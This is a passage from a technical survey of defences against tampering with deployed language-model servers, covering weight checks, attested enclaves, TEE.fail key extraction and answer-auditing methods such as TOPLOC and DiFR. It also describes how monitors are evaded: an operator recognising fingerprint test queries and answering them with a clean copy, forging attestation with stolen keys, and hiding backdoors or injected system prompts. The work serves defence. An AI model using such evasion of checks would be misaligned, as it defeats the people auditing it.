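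The chip holds the key and repeats the calculation as the weights arrive. A unit that matches its target waits in a buffer until the next unit also matches, and then the chip may compute with it. The results stay on the chip until the code for the whole segment matches. If it doesn't match, the chip discards them.

Changing one unit also changes the target for the next, so an attacker who guesses one check correctly has to guess again. With these settings, Qi and colleagues put the chance of altered weights entering the computation at about one in a billion, even if the attacker keeps guessing until the chip locks the key after 64 failures.

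SILK also protects temporary data that the model writes to memory. This includes activations, which are the intermediate results of each layer, and the key-value cache, which stores attention data from earlier tokens for reuse. An 8-bit number has 256 possible values, but these data use only the 255 from −127 to 127. SILK uses the spare value, −128, as a second way to write zero. Each zero can then store a check bit without changing the data. If a unit of data has too few zeros, SILK stores the remaining check bits in the least significant bits of other values.

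A check that covers only the weights would miss tampering with the key-value cache. Such tampering can affect several users if the server reuses the cache for requests that begin with the same text. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) proposes a software check for vLLM in which the server hashes each cache block when the block is complete and again before every reuse. If the hashes differ, the server deletes the block and recomputes it from the weights.

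In Qi and colleagues' tests, tampering with weights, activations or cached data never produced any output. Adding checks to the weights worsened perplexity by less than 0.4% on average in models with up to 14 billion weights. Reading all the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B took 0.41% longer than with no protection, and 1.95% longer with a similar design that used separate codes.

The timings come from a simulation of the circuit with models of half a billion weights or fewer, so they don't show how SILK would perform in a data center. An operator can't add SILK to an existing GPU with a software update. The checking circuit would be about a quarter the size of the small accelerator that Qi and colleagues simulated.

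### Protecting the check from the host

One objection to continuous checking is that an insider who controls the host can defeat a second check. Most of the continuous designs don't address it, because they assume that the attacker doesn't control the host.

| Design | What the operator has to trust |
|---|---|
| RADAR | The operating system's kernel and the processor's own memory |
| Sentry | The machine that runs the check |
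| Spoczynski and Melara's GPU hashing | An Intel enclave, the GPU, and a secure link between them |
| AttestLLM | The enclave, the hypervisor and the operating system |
| SILK | The chip, its key, and the software that adds the checks |

Spoczynski and Melara list tamper-proof checking as something future Intel hardware will make possible, not as a feature of their current software. Until then, an administrator could change the checking program like any other.

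These designs can still stop attackers who change the weights without controlling the host, such as GPUHammer's attacker or someone who sends new weights to an unprotected SGLang server. GPUBreach is harder to stop because its attacker could also overwrite any hashing code and expected values in the GPU's memory. SILK would resist this better than the other designs because its key never leaves the chip. An administrator could still have the trusted software prepare a malicious model, an attack that Qi and colleagues exclude from their threat model.

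Another approach is to put the check outside the machine. Paul and Zuzak (2025), in *Michscan*, detect changes to a model from the power that the device uses. A processor's power use varies slightly with the numbers it handles, so different weights leave a different pattern. Their method doesn't require access to the weights or cooperation from the model's owner:

1. While the device is known to be clean, the user runs the model 500 times on one fixed input and records the power use each time.
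2. A filter removes most of the noise. The user picks one recording as a template and measures how closely each of the other 499 resembles it.
3. Later, the user runs the same input five times and compares the new recordings with the template.
4. A statistical test estimates how likely the new similarity scores would be if nothing had changed. If the probability is below a chosen threshold, the user investigates.

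Paul and Zuzak tried this on one microcontroller with four very small models. They made 1,200 altered versions, some with backdoors, some trained on false data and some with a few flipped bits. With five recordings, Michscan detected all 1,200 and raised no false alarms in 400 tests of clean models. With three recordings, it detected only 9% to 27% of the bit-flip attacks and wrongly flagged 26% to 77% of the clean models.

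An intruder on the device can't edit the power meter's reading directly, which is an advantage over software checks. But an intruder who recognized the fixed input could run a clean copy of the model for that input only, if the device had room for one. A faulty component or a change in temperature can also cause a false alarm.

Michscan is far from working on an inference server. Each device needs its own template. The microcontroller ran only the model, while a server GPU handles many requests at once, which would make its power use much harder to interpret. Paul and Zuzak say their method can't currently run on commercial cloud services because customers can't access detailed power readings.

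### Authorized updates

A continuous check has to distinguish an attack from a legitimate update. This is easy on a server whose weights rarely change, but in reinforcement learning each new version of the weights needs a new reference value.

The cost of a new reference value varies a lot. RADAR only has to add up the weights again. With a Merkle tree, changing one block requires new hashes only on the path from that block to the root. Gan and Ghodsi also tested lattice hashing, which adds up the hashes of all the blocks, so a program can update the total without reading the rest of the model:

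new total = old total − hash of old block + hash of new block

AttestLLM and SILK are much less convenient when the weights change often. AttestLLM has to train the watermark into the new weights, and SILK's preparation takes about twice as long as ordinary quantization. Neither could keep up with the 7-second updates that LMSYS reported for a trillion-weight model. Michscan would need a new set of recordings after every update.

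Even fast continuous checking doesn't replace signed updates, because someone must still approve the new reference value. If the server calculates that value from whatever weights arrive, an attacker who uses the update function gets a valid reference value for the malicious weights, and the check then protects those weights from further tampering.

A method for small devices could help detect both unauthorized updates and temporary swaps. *Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity in Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (2024) describes RATA, a system in which hardware records the time of the last change to the program's memory, and software on the device can't alter the record. An outside verifier compares this time with that of the last authorized update. If the operator updated the program at 09:00 and the record shows a change at 09:30, someone has tampered with the program, even if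 they restored the original a minute later.

An AI server would need similar hardware to monitor writes to the GPU's memory. Rowhammer flips bits without writing to them, so the monitor would probably not record it. Hashing would detect those flips, and the record of write times would reveal temporary swaps, so an operator would want both.

### What weight checks miss

Checking the weights more often doesn't help if the attacker changes the chat template, the GPU's code, a parser or a relay instead of the weights. SILK checks more of the computation than the other designs, but it would still correctly process a prompt that someone had altered before it reached the chip.

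A hash of the base model also does not cover an adapter's weights. Spoczynski and Melara say a check should cover both and record that they belong together.

An operator could extend continuous checking to some other parts of the pipeline with little overhead. A chat template is usually a few kilobytes of text, so the server could hash it for every request. The server could also hash the GPU's code and its own libraries in memory at regular intervals. However, just-in-time compilation produces new code while the server runs, and each new piece would need its own approved hash.

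Even checks with complete coverage would mainly reassure the operator, since a customer would still have to trust the operator's report of the results. The customer could send test questions or ask for evidence from hardware that the operator doesn't control.

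## The view that the whole pipeline should run in attested isolation

Continuous checks detect a change after someone has made it, and an administrator who controls the host may be able to switch them off. An operator could instead prevent the change by running the server inside an enclave, where the host's administrators can't write to its memory. Before sending a question, a customer can use attestation to confirm which software started in the enclave.

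Running the whole pipeline in an attested enclave answers the argument that a second check is pointless on a machine the attacker controls. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, assumes that the attacker controls everything outside the enclave, including the host, the network and the storage that holds the encrypted weights. The hardware itself blocks access to the enclave's memory, so the protection doesn't depend on a checking program that an insider could disable before overwriting the weights. Amazon, Google and Microsoft already offer machines with enclaves, so operators don't have to wait for a new chip, as they would with SILK.

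### Modelwrap, from download to GPU

Tinfoil's Modelwrap is a working example. Tinfoil sells hosting built on it, so its account is a vendor's description of its own product, but the code is open source and outsiders can repeat the main step. It works as follows:

1. Modelwrap downloads one exact version of a model from Hugging Face, compares the files with Hugging Face's checksums, and packs them into a read-only disk image with a fixed layout.
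2. It builds a Merkle tree over the image and outputs the root hash. Anyone who runs Modelwrap on the same public model should get the same hash.
3. As described earlier, Tinfoil puts the root hash into the measured startup settings, and dm-verity checks each block against it when vLLM reads the weights.
4. The customer's software compares the root hash in the signed report with the published one.

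The hardware signs the report at launch, so the report gives assurance about later disk reads but does not record them. Tinfoil argues that a signature check alone is weaker, because the software that manages virtual machines on the host could alter the disk between the check and the load. For example, if someone checked a signature at 09:00, a malicious host could swap a block at 09:01, and vLLM would load the swapped block at 09:02. With dm-verity, the read at 09:02 would fail.

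Besides taking 0.8% more storage, the image has to be built once, which took 5 seconds for a 549 MB model and just over 13 minutes for a 554 GB one. The slowdown in loading matters more. On a fast disk with nothing in the cache, loading took about 80% longer. Kliukovkin's figure was much smaller because the hashing ran during a slow download, when the processor had plenty of idle time. Tinfoil expects a newer version of Linux to speed up the checked reads by roughly 35%.

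Modelwrap also works for a private model. The owner builds the image, and users can't see the weights, but they can confirm that they get the same root hash every time, which shows that the model hasn't changed.

Tinfoil acknowledges that dm-verity stops protecting the weights once they are in GPU memory. After that, they are safe only if nothing outside the enclave can write to that memory and nothing inside it writes to it incorrectly. The enclave therefore has to include the GPU. Some GPUs, such as NVIDIA's H100, have their own protected mode and exchange encrypted data with the CPU. An operator can also attach an ordinary GPU to an enclave on the CPU, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic say this isn't fully secure, because data passes between the two unencrypted. Their analysis excludes the connections between GPUs. A 140 GB model split across four GPUs would use those connections for every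 token, so its operator would need to protect them too.

### Measuring templates, settings and code

Modelwrap's image contains the model's configuration as well as its weights. If the chat template and tokenizer are in the model's folder, the root hash covers them, so editing either would change the hash. The operator still has to measure everything that comes from outside that folder.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes running the whole pipeline in attested isolation when a public agency uses a language model to help score grant applications. The hardware measures the weights, prompt template, scoring rubric, security settings and inference software together. The agency signs a list of approved hashes and stores it in a public log before scoring begins, so it can't secretly change what counts as approved afterwards. The same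 method could give Grok's users evidence that the server is using the system prompt xAI published.

Bicakci's design handles one part of preprocessing outside the enclave, where a separate program converts each application to plain text and removes hidden content that might contain instructions for the model. An insider could tamper with this step, for example by deleting a paragraph, so the system records hashes of the original file and the converted text. An auditor can then repeat the conversion and compare. This works only if the conversion gives the same result every time. Running the converter inside the enclave would protect it better, but would also put the model next to a complicated program that processes strangers' files.

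The following table applies the same idea to a server like the one in the running example.

| Part of the pipeline | How the launch measurement can cover it | What could still change after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Weight files | Root hash in the startup settings | The copy in GPU memory |
| Tokenizer and chat template in the model's folder | The same root hash | The copies in the API server's memory |
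| Launch settings, including a replacement template | Measured settings or software image | Anything a request can override |
| Server code, parsers and filters | Measured software image | Code that the server compiles while running |
| Adapters | A root hash for the adapter's files | Adapters that the server loads later |

An administrator could make any of the changes in the last column on an ordinary machine, but only the measured software can make them in an enclave. An enclave also blocks the route Copy Fail opened between containers, because it keeps its file cache in its own memory and doesn't share the cache with other customers.

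A matching measurement is useful only if someone knows what the measured software does. If an operator had installed one of the malicious LiteLLM packages while building the image, the hardware would have measured it and signed the result. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (September 2026) warns that an approved runtime can likewise load a poisoned model. Microsoft wants evidence of both what is running and where each component came from.

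Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend letting every party read the enclave's source code and making the build reproducible, meaning that anyone who compiles the same source gets exactly the same program. Without a reproducible build, whoever builds the program could add a hidden function that doesn't appear in the source. They also advise starting from an empty container image and adding only the libraries the server needs. This is a lot of work because a typical inference server depends on many packages.

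### Tying each answer to the weights

A launch report doesn't show which answers came from the enclave. Two designs from the University of Waterloo and the Vector Institute add a signed record for each answer. The design in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) is meant to let several parties question a model about private data without seeing one another's data. The design in *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) is meant to let regulators test AI agents without seeing the developer's weights. The researchers tested both designs with Intel's virtual-machine enclaves (TDX) and an H100 in its protected mode.

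In the Trusted Model Environment, the record for an answer is

record = Sign( H( *s*, *x*, *w*, *y* ), *n* )

where *s* is the system prompt, *x* the signed hash of the input, *w* the signed hash of the weights, *y* the answer, and *n* a random number that the customer supplies so that nobody can reuse an old record. Suppose the model in the loan example writes "approve" and someone changes it to "deny" on the way to the applicant. The applicant's software hashes the answer it received, gets a different value from the one in the record, and rejects it. KNOX signs the weights, input and answer in a similar way and adds evidence from the GPU.

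The records add little overhead. In KNOX, producing a hardware report takes about 4 milliseconds. To avoid requesting one for every answer, the enclave creates its own signing key at startup, and the hardware attests to that key once. Each later signature takes about 0.1 milliseconds. Duddu and colleagues put KNOX's total overhead, including its checks on what an agent does, at under 1%. In one application of the Trusted Model Environment, requesting hardware reports directly added 0.07% to 0.13% overhead.

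These figures don't include the overhead of running the model in an enclave. In earlier benchmarks on data-center hardware, that overhead was less than 7%, far below the severalfold slowdown on the small Arm board in the AttestLLM tests.

Both designs hash the weights only once and then reuse the result. Duddu and He hash them at startup, which took 58 to 65 seconds for models with 7 to 9 billion weights. At that rate, the 140 GB model would take eight or nine minutes, which is too long to repeat for every answer. If the weights were hashed at 09:00 and something inside the enclave altered them at 09:30, every later record would still carry the original hash and a valid signature.

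Duddu and He handle the input more carefully by hashing the copy that is already in the enclave's protected memory, so nobody outside can change it between the hash and its use. If a dataset is too large to keep there, the enclave checks each piece when it reads it. They also hash any adapter together with the base model, which would reveal a malicious adapter that was present at startup.

An operator could keep the weight hash from going stale by recomputing it on the GPU, as Gan and Ghodsi's faster methods would allow, and putting the latest result in each record. The enclave would protect the checking program from the host, which most continuous designs can't do on their own. Neither Waterloo paper tries this combination.

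### Taking away the administrator's tools

Apple went further with the system it introduced in 2024 to handle requests that are too demanding for its phones and computers. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes servers built on the company's own chips, with strict rules about what can run or change:

- A server runs only code on a list that Apple has signed and approved for that particular machine. Nobody can add to the list while the server is running.
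- The server can't compile or inject new code after it starts.
- The model's files have the same integrity protection as the code.
- Administrators have no remote login, no debugger and no general-purpose log. Only measurements and log entries of types that Apple has defined in advance can leave the machine.
- The user's device encrypts a request only for servers whose measured software appears in a public log, and nobody can remove an entry from that log without detection.

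The first two rules block many of the attacks described earlier, including patches from injected programs and libraries planted after the build. They also rule out the just-in-time compilation that vLLM uses by default. Apple wrote its own inference software for these servers, which few operators could afford to do. The contents list of Apple's security guide, as copied on ConductAtlas, includes an appendix on services whose configuration an administrator can still update at runtime.

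In 2026, Apple extended the system to Google Cloud, using Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the company supplements enclaves there by measuring the host's operating system and firmware and applying the ban on administrator access to them. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer. Even so, the project shows that an operator can apply most of these rules to GPUs that others can buy.

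Attested isolation makes faults harder to diagnose. Privacy rules slowed Anthropic's search for its serving faults in 2025, and engineers who can't log in, attach a debugger or write new log entries would probably take longer still. An operator has to weigh this against the risk of an insider attack, since accidental faults are much more common than such attacks.

### Isolation without an enclave

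An operator that trusts its own administrators can get some of the benefit from ordinary operating-system features. These features are cheaper and work on any server, but a customer has to take the operator's word that they are turned on.

If the files in the server's container are read-only, an intruder who breaks in can't edit the template or a parser on disk. They may still be able to change the copies in memory, but those changes disappear at the next restart.

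A tokenizer only needs to read one folder and pass token numbers to the engine, so it can run as its own process without the right to open network connections, start other programs or use the GPU. An attacker who exploits a flaw in it then gains much less. On Google Cloud, Apple reads the incoming network data for each request in a dedicated process, restarts the shared inference software often, and keeps the decryption keys in a separate virtual machine that receives no outside input.

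KNOX uses three Linux features to restrict the process that runs an agent's tools. Seccomp limits which operating-system functions the process can call, Landlock limits which files it can open, and resource limits cap how many processes it can start and how large a file it can write. KNOX's monitor, which compares each tool call with an approved plan, stopped 74% of forbidden actions in 100 test cases. It missed some that happened inside a tool, where it can't detect them. With the Linux restrictions added, KNOX stopped all of them.

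Running components in separate processes limits the damage from an attack but doesn't stop a compromised process from sending false data. An attacker who controls the tokenizer can still send the token IDs for "allow" when the user wrote "deny". Separate processes can also share too much, as Triton's Python backend did with its shared memory.

*No shared GPUs.* Giving each customer a whole card, and keeping unreviewed code off it, guards against the GPU Rowhammer attacks described earlier.

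Enclaves and these restrictions work well together, but an attestation report may not cover both. Duddu and colleagues point out that the hardware measures KNOX's kernel at launch, but KNOX sets up its restrictions later, for each prompt, so the report doesn't prove that the restrictions are active. Adding them to a measurement that the hardware updates while the system runs would solve this, but the researchers leave that to future work.

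### Flaws inside the enclave

A remote client may be able to break into an enclave without attacking the hardware. The server inside has to read what the client sends, and if it has a flaw like the one in Triton, the client can run code with the server's privileges. That code can change the weights, the template or the answers. The attestation report will still match because it describes the software at launch, and the operator approved that software with the flaw in it.

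An attacker who controls the host has more to work with, because all of the enclave's traffic passes through the host. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that such an attacker could impersonate an outside server, such as the one that supplies decryption keys, and exploit a flaw in the enclave's handling of the reply. They also describe two errors that would let this attacker in without a new flaw:

- *Debug mode.* The attacker starts the enclave in a mode that allows outside monitoring. The customer's software and the key server should both refuse an enclave in this mode.
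- *Old versions.* The attacker starts an earlier version of the enclave that has a known flaw but still counts as approved. The operator has to withdraw approval from old versions promptly.

Microsoft recommends releasing weights and keys on a lease that expires unless the machine keeps providing fresh evidence that it matches the approved state. This helps with old versions, since the operator can decline to renew their leases. The renewal checks wouldn't reveal a change in memory if the fresh evidence only repeated the launch measurement.

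The enclave hardware can also have flaws. According to a timeline by the blog Unmitigated Risk, CacheWarp in 2023 was the first attack to defeat the integrity protection of AMD's SEV-SNP enclaves using software alone. In 2025, Google found a weakness in how AMD processors check updates to their internal code that let an attacker load malicious updates. Both attacks require administrator control of the host but no physical access, and enclaves are meant to protect against the host's administrator.

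### Update functions left on

An enclave blocks writes from outside, but an update function makes the server write the new weights. If an operator runs SGLang in an enclave and leaves its weight-update functions open, any client that can reach them over the network can replace the model, though it also needs a key if the operator has set one. dm-verity doesn't help when the new weights arrive in the request, because the server never reads them from the protected disk.

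Attestation does help in one respect. If the measurement covers the launch settings, a customer can check whether the functions are on and refuse a server that has them on. For a service whose weights should stay the same for weeks, the customer has no good reason to accept such a server.

Some services do need to update their weights. Nagaraj (2026), in *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI*, considers models that keep learning while in use, and proposes recording every version in a chain of hashes:

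*h*ₜ = H( *W*ₜ, *h*ₜ₋₁, H(*B*ₜ) )

Here *W*ₜ is the set of weights after update *t*, *B*ₜ is the data that produced the update, and *h*ₜ₋₁ is the previous hash in the chain. Because each hash depends on the one before, an operator who rewrote an old entry would change every later hash. The updates happen inside an enclave, which signs hashes of the old weights, the change and the data.

An attacker who replaced the weights through an update function would leave a permanent entry in the chain that matches no approved update. The chain doesn't prevent the replacement, and someone still has to compare its entries with a list of approved updates. Like signed updates, the chain would be slow for reinforcement learning.

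### Answers that change after they leave

Nagaraj also considers an operator who runs an approved model in an enclave and then alters its answers after they leave. Every signature from the enclave is still valid, but the user reads the altered answer. This requires only control of a proxy between the enclave and the user, so an attacker who breaks into that proxy could do it too. The operator could also run a second, unapproved model on an ordinary server and send some of its answers in place of the enclave's.

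The customer's software can keep proxies and relays from reading or usefully changing the data they carry by encrypting each request so that only the enclave can decrypt it, and by accepting only a reply encrypted in the same session. Apple's devices encrypt requests this way. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe another arrangement, in which the service provider decrypts the request before passing it to the enclave and can therefore alter both the question and the answer.

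The other way is to check the enclave's signature against the exact text received, as with the record in the Trusted Model Environment. In both cases, the software has to reject any answer that fails the check or has no signature. If it shows unsigned answers with a small warning, the operator can avoid the check by leaving the signature off.

Most people use a chatbot through a web page or app that the operator supplies, and a dishonest operator could supply one that reports that attestation succeeded without checking anything. Attestation is therefore much more useful to a company that writes its own client or uses one that outsiders have inspected.

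### TEE.fail: reading keys from the memory bus

Attestation depends on a secret key in the hardware. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed a way to extract such keys from current servers. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes the attack, which uses a device between the processor and its memory to record everything that passes between them. The device's parts cost less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025).

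The enclave encrypts its memory, so the device reads only encrypted data. However, Intel (2025) explains that when the data can take only a few values, an attacker can build a dictionary that matches each encrypted value with the original. For example, if an enclave keeps writing either 0 or 1 to the same place, the device reads only two different encrypted values. Once the attacker works out which is which, they can read every later write to that place. If the sequence of 0s and 1s depends on a secret key, the attacker can recover the key.

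Chuang and colleagues extracted cryptographic keys from Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP enclaves, in some cases including the attestation keys of fully updated machines that still counted as trustworthy. They also showed that someone with a stolen attestation key can defeat NVIDIA's GPU protection and run an AI model without an enclave.

The device only reads memory, so it doesn't change any weights, but it undermines the evidence of which model is running. With a stolen key, an operator could sign a report containing the correct root hash for the 140 GB model while serving a cheaper or backdoored model on an ordinary machine. The customer's software would find the signature valid and accept the answers.

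The attacker has to open the server and install the device. Briefly's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, a summary of an Ars Technica report, adds that the attacker must also control the host's operating system and that the attack takes only minutes. Data-center staff or a service operator that owns its servers could do this, but a remote client or another tenant can't.

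AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that physical attacks are out of scope for its enclaves and that AMD won't provide a fix. Intel also considers physical attacks out of scope. KNOX excludes them too, and Duddu and colleagues say its guarantees would apply once manufacturers have defended against attacks like TEE.fail.

Apple plans for an attacker with physical access. For its own servers, it photographs the components in high resolution before sealing each machine, fits a tamper switch, and has an outside observer monitor the checks at the data center. It also hides users' identities from the system that distributes requests, so an attacker who has opened one server can't direct a particular person's requests to it. On Google Cloud, Apple keeps a tamper-evident ledger of every machine in the fleet.

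That wouldn't stop a stolen key from working, but Apple also requires evidence from at least two independent manufacturers for any component that could leak users' data. So a key stolen from an Intel processor should not be enough to pass off an ordinary machine as an approved one.

The threat from TEE.fail depends on whom the enclave is meant to keep out. A company that wants to keep intruders and its own remote administrators out of its server loses little protection, provided it controls who can enter the data center. A customer who distrusts an operator with its own servers loses much more, because that operator can install the device in private. The customer is better off if the operator rents servers from a separate cloud provider, since the operator would then need the provider's help to open them.

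## The view that the results should be checked, not the machine

TEE.fail showed that an operator with its own servers may be able to forge an attestation report. A customer can check the answers instead of relying on the report. Tampering with a chat template or a proxy changes what the user receives, just as tampering with the weights does. Checking the results could therefore detect a change in any layer, including one the operator made on purpose.

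Checking the results could also detect honest mistakes. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) gives Anthropic's serving faults as an example. It also cites tests of companies that serve the open model Kimi K2, in which some companies scored only 61% to 72% similarity to a reference version on rough measures of tool use.

Checking results doesn't help against an intruder who only copies users' messages, because the answers stay the same. Checking also requires the customer to have some way of knowing what the right answer would have been.

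### Test questions that react to tampering

A model's owner can record its answers to some test questions before deployment and ask the same questions later. In *TamperNN*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) looked for questions whose answers are especially likely to change if someone alters the weights. They studied image classifiers that return only a category. Altering the weights moves the boundaries between categories, so an image close to a boundary, which they call a marker, may change category when a typical image doesn't.

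One of their methods makes small random changes to every weight and keeps the images whose assigned categories change most easily. Another creates images close to a boundary between categories. They tested the markers on small digit classifiers and five large face classifiers, against changes that included backdoors and quantization.

If each marker has a probability *p* of changing category, independently of the others, the chance that *s* markers reveal the tampering is

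1 − (1 − *p*)^*s*

To detect tampering 99% of the time, the owner needs 7 markers if *p* is 50%, but 459 if *p* is 1%.

Le Merrer and Trédan assume that the attacker doesn't know the markers. An operator who knew them could answer them with a copy of the original model and use the altered model for all other queries.

### How an operator can recognize the test

Keeping the markers secret may not be enough. Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Fingerprinting Paradox* that tests are easier to recognize the more sensitive they are to tampering.

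For one published method, test images changed category 45.8% of the time when the researchers modified the model. Ordinary images did so 7.1% of the time. A dishonest operator can exploit this difference by running each incoming image through the original model and a modified copy, and treating it as a test if the two disagree. This rule would recognize 45.8% of the test images and correctly pass 92.9% of the ordinary ones. The average of those two rates is 69.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. In general, the operator can achieve an average of at least

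(1 + Δ) / 2

where Δ is the difference between the two rates of change, here 0.387.

Hoque and colleagues then trained better detectors, which use the model's output and internal values from a single run. They tested them on five published methods, with three types of image classifier and three datasets. When the operator knew which method the owner used, the detectors recognized 96% to 100% of test images on average and wrongly flagged no more than 5% of ordinary ones. When the training data left out the owner's method, they recognized at least 98% of the images from three methods, but only 54% and 66% from the other two.

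Special test images become much less useful when the operator uses a trained detector to filter them out. To see ten changed answers with 95% probability, an owner would then need 2,589 queries with the best of the five methods and more than 700,000 with the worst, compared with 221 using ordinary images. The special images kept an advantage in a few cases where the operator had trained the detector on a different method from the one the owner used. In the best of these cases for the owner, 66 queries were enough.

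Hoque and colleagues also designed test images that look more ordinary to the model. Even an operator who knew the method recognized only 60% of them. But the images changed category only 7.2% of the time, so the owner gained almost nothing by using them.

The theorem explains only part of these results. One of the five methods produced images only slightly more sensitive than ordinary ones, yet the detector recognized 99.8% of them, probably from traces the method leaves in its images. A better method might leave fewer traces. The experiments also cover only image classifiers, not language models.

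The evasion requires control over how the server handles each query. An attacker who uses GPUHammer to damage another customer's weights doesn't have that control, so markers could still reveal the damage. Markers would be of little use against a backdoor in a chat template unless a test question happened to contain the trigger.

### Rerunning requests on a trusted copy

An auditor can instead choose requests that the server has already answered, rerun them on a trusted copy of the model, and compare the results. Because the auditor chooses the requests afterwards, the operator can't give them special treatment. The auditor needs the weights, which are easy to get for an open model. For private models, *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes that the client rerun selected parts of the computation inside an enclave.

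Results are hard to check mainly because two machines that haven't been tampered with can give different results for the same input. Computers round numbers, so the order of additions matters. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. The order on a GPU depends on the hardware, the software and how many requests the server processes together. A tiny difference can change one token and then everything after it. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a model with no deliberate randomness gave 80 different answers to the same input over 1,000 runs.

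The auditor therefore has to tolerate some difference, and tampering that stays within that tolerance will go undetected. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) sets the tolerance by comparing honest runs on different machines. For every 32 tokens, the server stores the 128 largest values from the model's last layer in a 258-byte record. It uses the largest values because rounding affects them less than small ones. The auditor recomputes the values and mainly counts how many have a different exponent, the part of a floating-point number that gives its rough size.

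| What differed between the server and the auditor | Mismatched exponents out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Only the GPU or the attention software | At most 28 |
| An added system prompt, such as "always praise tacos" | At least 67 |
| The model | At least 125 |

Ong and colleagues set the limit at 38, which separated honest from altered runs without error in their tests. The record adds about 0.26 milliseconds per token on the server. Checking is faster than generating because the auditor already has the whole text and can process all its tokens at once.

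Ong and colleagues warn that the method may not reliably distinguish 8-bit from 16-bit arithmetic on different machines, and that slight retraining or minor changes to a prompt are harder to detect.

TOPLOC also can't show how the server chose the words. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a dishonest server can write any text, run the correct model over it, and record valid values. If an attacker adds 3 to the score for "deny" in the loan example, the record will still match.

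DiFR solves this by making the random choice of tokens repeatable. The server and the auditor agree on a seed, which determines a random number *g* for each possible token. The server must choose the token with the highest value of

score + *T* × *g*

where *T* is the temperature. Suppose *T* is 1, "approve" has a score of 2 and a random number of 0.3, and "deny" has 1 and 0.9. The totals are 2.3 and 1.9, so the server should choose "approve". If it reports "deny", the auditor records a gap of 0.4. Rounding usually changes the choice only when two tokens are nearly tied, so honest gaps are small. In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly.

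The auditor averages the gaps over many tokens and compares that average with those from honest runs. Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, focusing on false-alarm rates of up to 1%. DiFR almost perfectly distinguished 4-bit copies from the originals within 300 tokens. Detecting a less precise key-value cache typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

Hardware differences made the test less sensitive. When the honest runs of the largest model came from both A100 and H200 GPUs, DiFR couldn't reliably detect a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. When the server and auditor used the same type of GPU and the same software, it could detect the change within a few thousand tokens. The method adds no overhead for the operator, but the operator has to share the seed. Without the seed, an auditor can still test a public service by setting the temperature to 0.

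An exact comparison may also be possible. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that most rounding differences are predictable. An auditor can reproduce the internal values bit for bit if the operator records the GPU type, the exact weights, the software versions, how the model was split across GPUs, and how many requests the server processed together at each step. The exception was some quantization code where parallel threads add to the same number in an unpredictable order.

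Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the GPU's rounding on an ordinary processor, so the auditor doesn't need the same GPU. Its results exactly matched those of four types of NVIDIA GPU on the main components of a 4-billion-parameter model. If this works for larger models, an attacker could no longer pass off tampering as rounding.

### Where the rerun should start

An audit's result depends on which copy of the request the auditor uses. Suppose an altered chat template adds a hidden instruction. The tokens that the server reports already include that instruction, so the trusted model gives the same bad answer when run on them, and the audit passes. If the auditor instead applies the approved template and tokenizer to the user's original message, the instruction is missing and the answers should differ. TOPLOC could detect the added system prompts because the auditor's prompt didn't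 include them.

The auditor should also use the answer as the customer received it, since a relay may have changed the text after the server logged it.

| Change | Rerun from the server's reported tokens | Rerun from the customer's own records |
|---|---|---|
| Weights or GPU code | Can detect it | Can detect it |
| Chat template, tokenizer or system prompt | Misses it | Can detect it |
| Rule for choosing tokens | DiFR can detect it, TOPLOC can't | DiFR can detect it, TOPLOC can't |
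| Answer rewritten by a filter or relay | Misses it | Can detect it |
| Image that changes when it shrinks | Misses it | Misses it if the auditor resizes it the same way |

An audit that starts from the customer's records requires customers to keep their requests and show them to the auditor, which may be unacceptable for private conversations. The operator also has to disclose its system prompt and filters, or the auditor will mistake approved processing for tampering. A rerun can't reveal a backdoor in the approved model, because the trusted copy has it too.

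### How many requests to audit

If tampering affects a fraction *p* of requests and the auditor chooses *k* of them at random, the chance of including at least one affected request is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Auditing a sample of requests works well against widespread tampering. If an operator uses a cheaper model for one request in 1,000, an audit of 3,200 requests has a 96% chance of including at least one that the cheaper model answered. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, Cankaya estimates that the arithmetic for 3,200 requests a day, averaging 6,000 tokens each, would occupy about three high-end server processors. Reproducing the GPU's rounding would require at least ten times as many.

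It works badly for rare triggers. If a backdoor fires on one request in a million, auditing 10,000 random requests gives

1 − 0.999999^10,000 ≈ 0.01

or about a 1% chance of including one. The auditor would need about 3 million requests to reach 95%. These are only the chances of including a bad answer. The comparison could still miss it if the auditor averaged one altered word with thousands of normal ones. Karvonen and colleagues had this problem with a simulated fault that affected 1% of tokens, and reduced it by giving more weight to rare, large gaps.

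Auditing every request would solve the sampling problem but take a lot of computing, because processing a finished text is often only three to five times as fast as generating it. An auditor could instead check every request where tampering would be most profitable, such as those that led an agent to send money or confidential data. Even then, the audit would usually find the tampering only after the agent had acted.

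### Proofs that check part of the computation

A server can send a cryptographic proof with each answer to show that it ran the model correctly, and the client can check the proof without running the model. Complete proofs are still very slow to produce. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) measured one system, zkLLM, which took 388 seconds to produce each proof for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-7B.

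Their own method checks only a small part of the computation:

1. The model's publisher releases the root hash of a Merkle tree over the weights.
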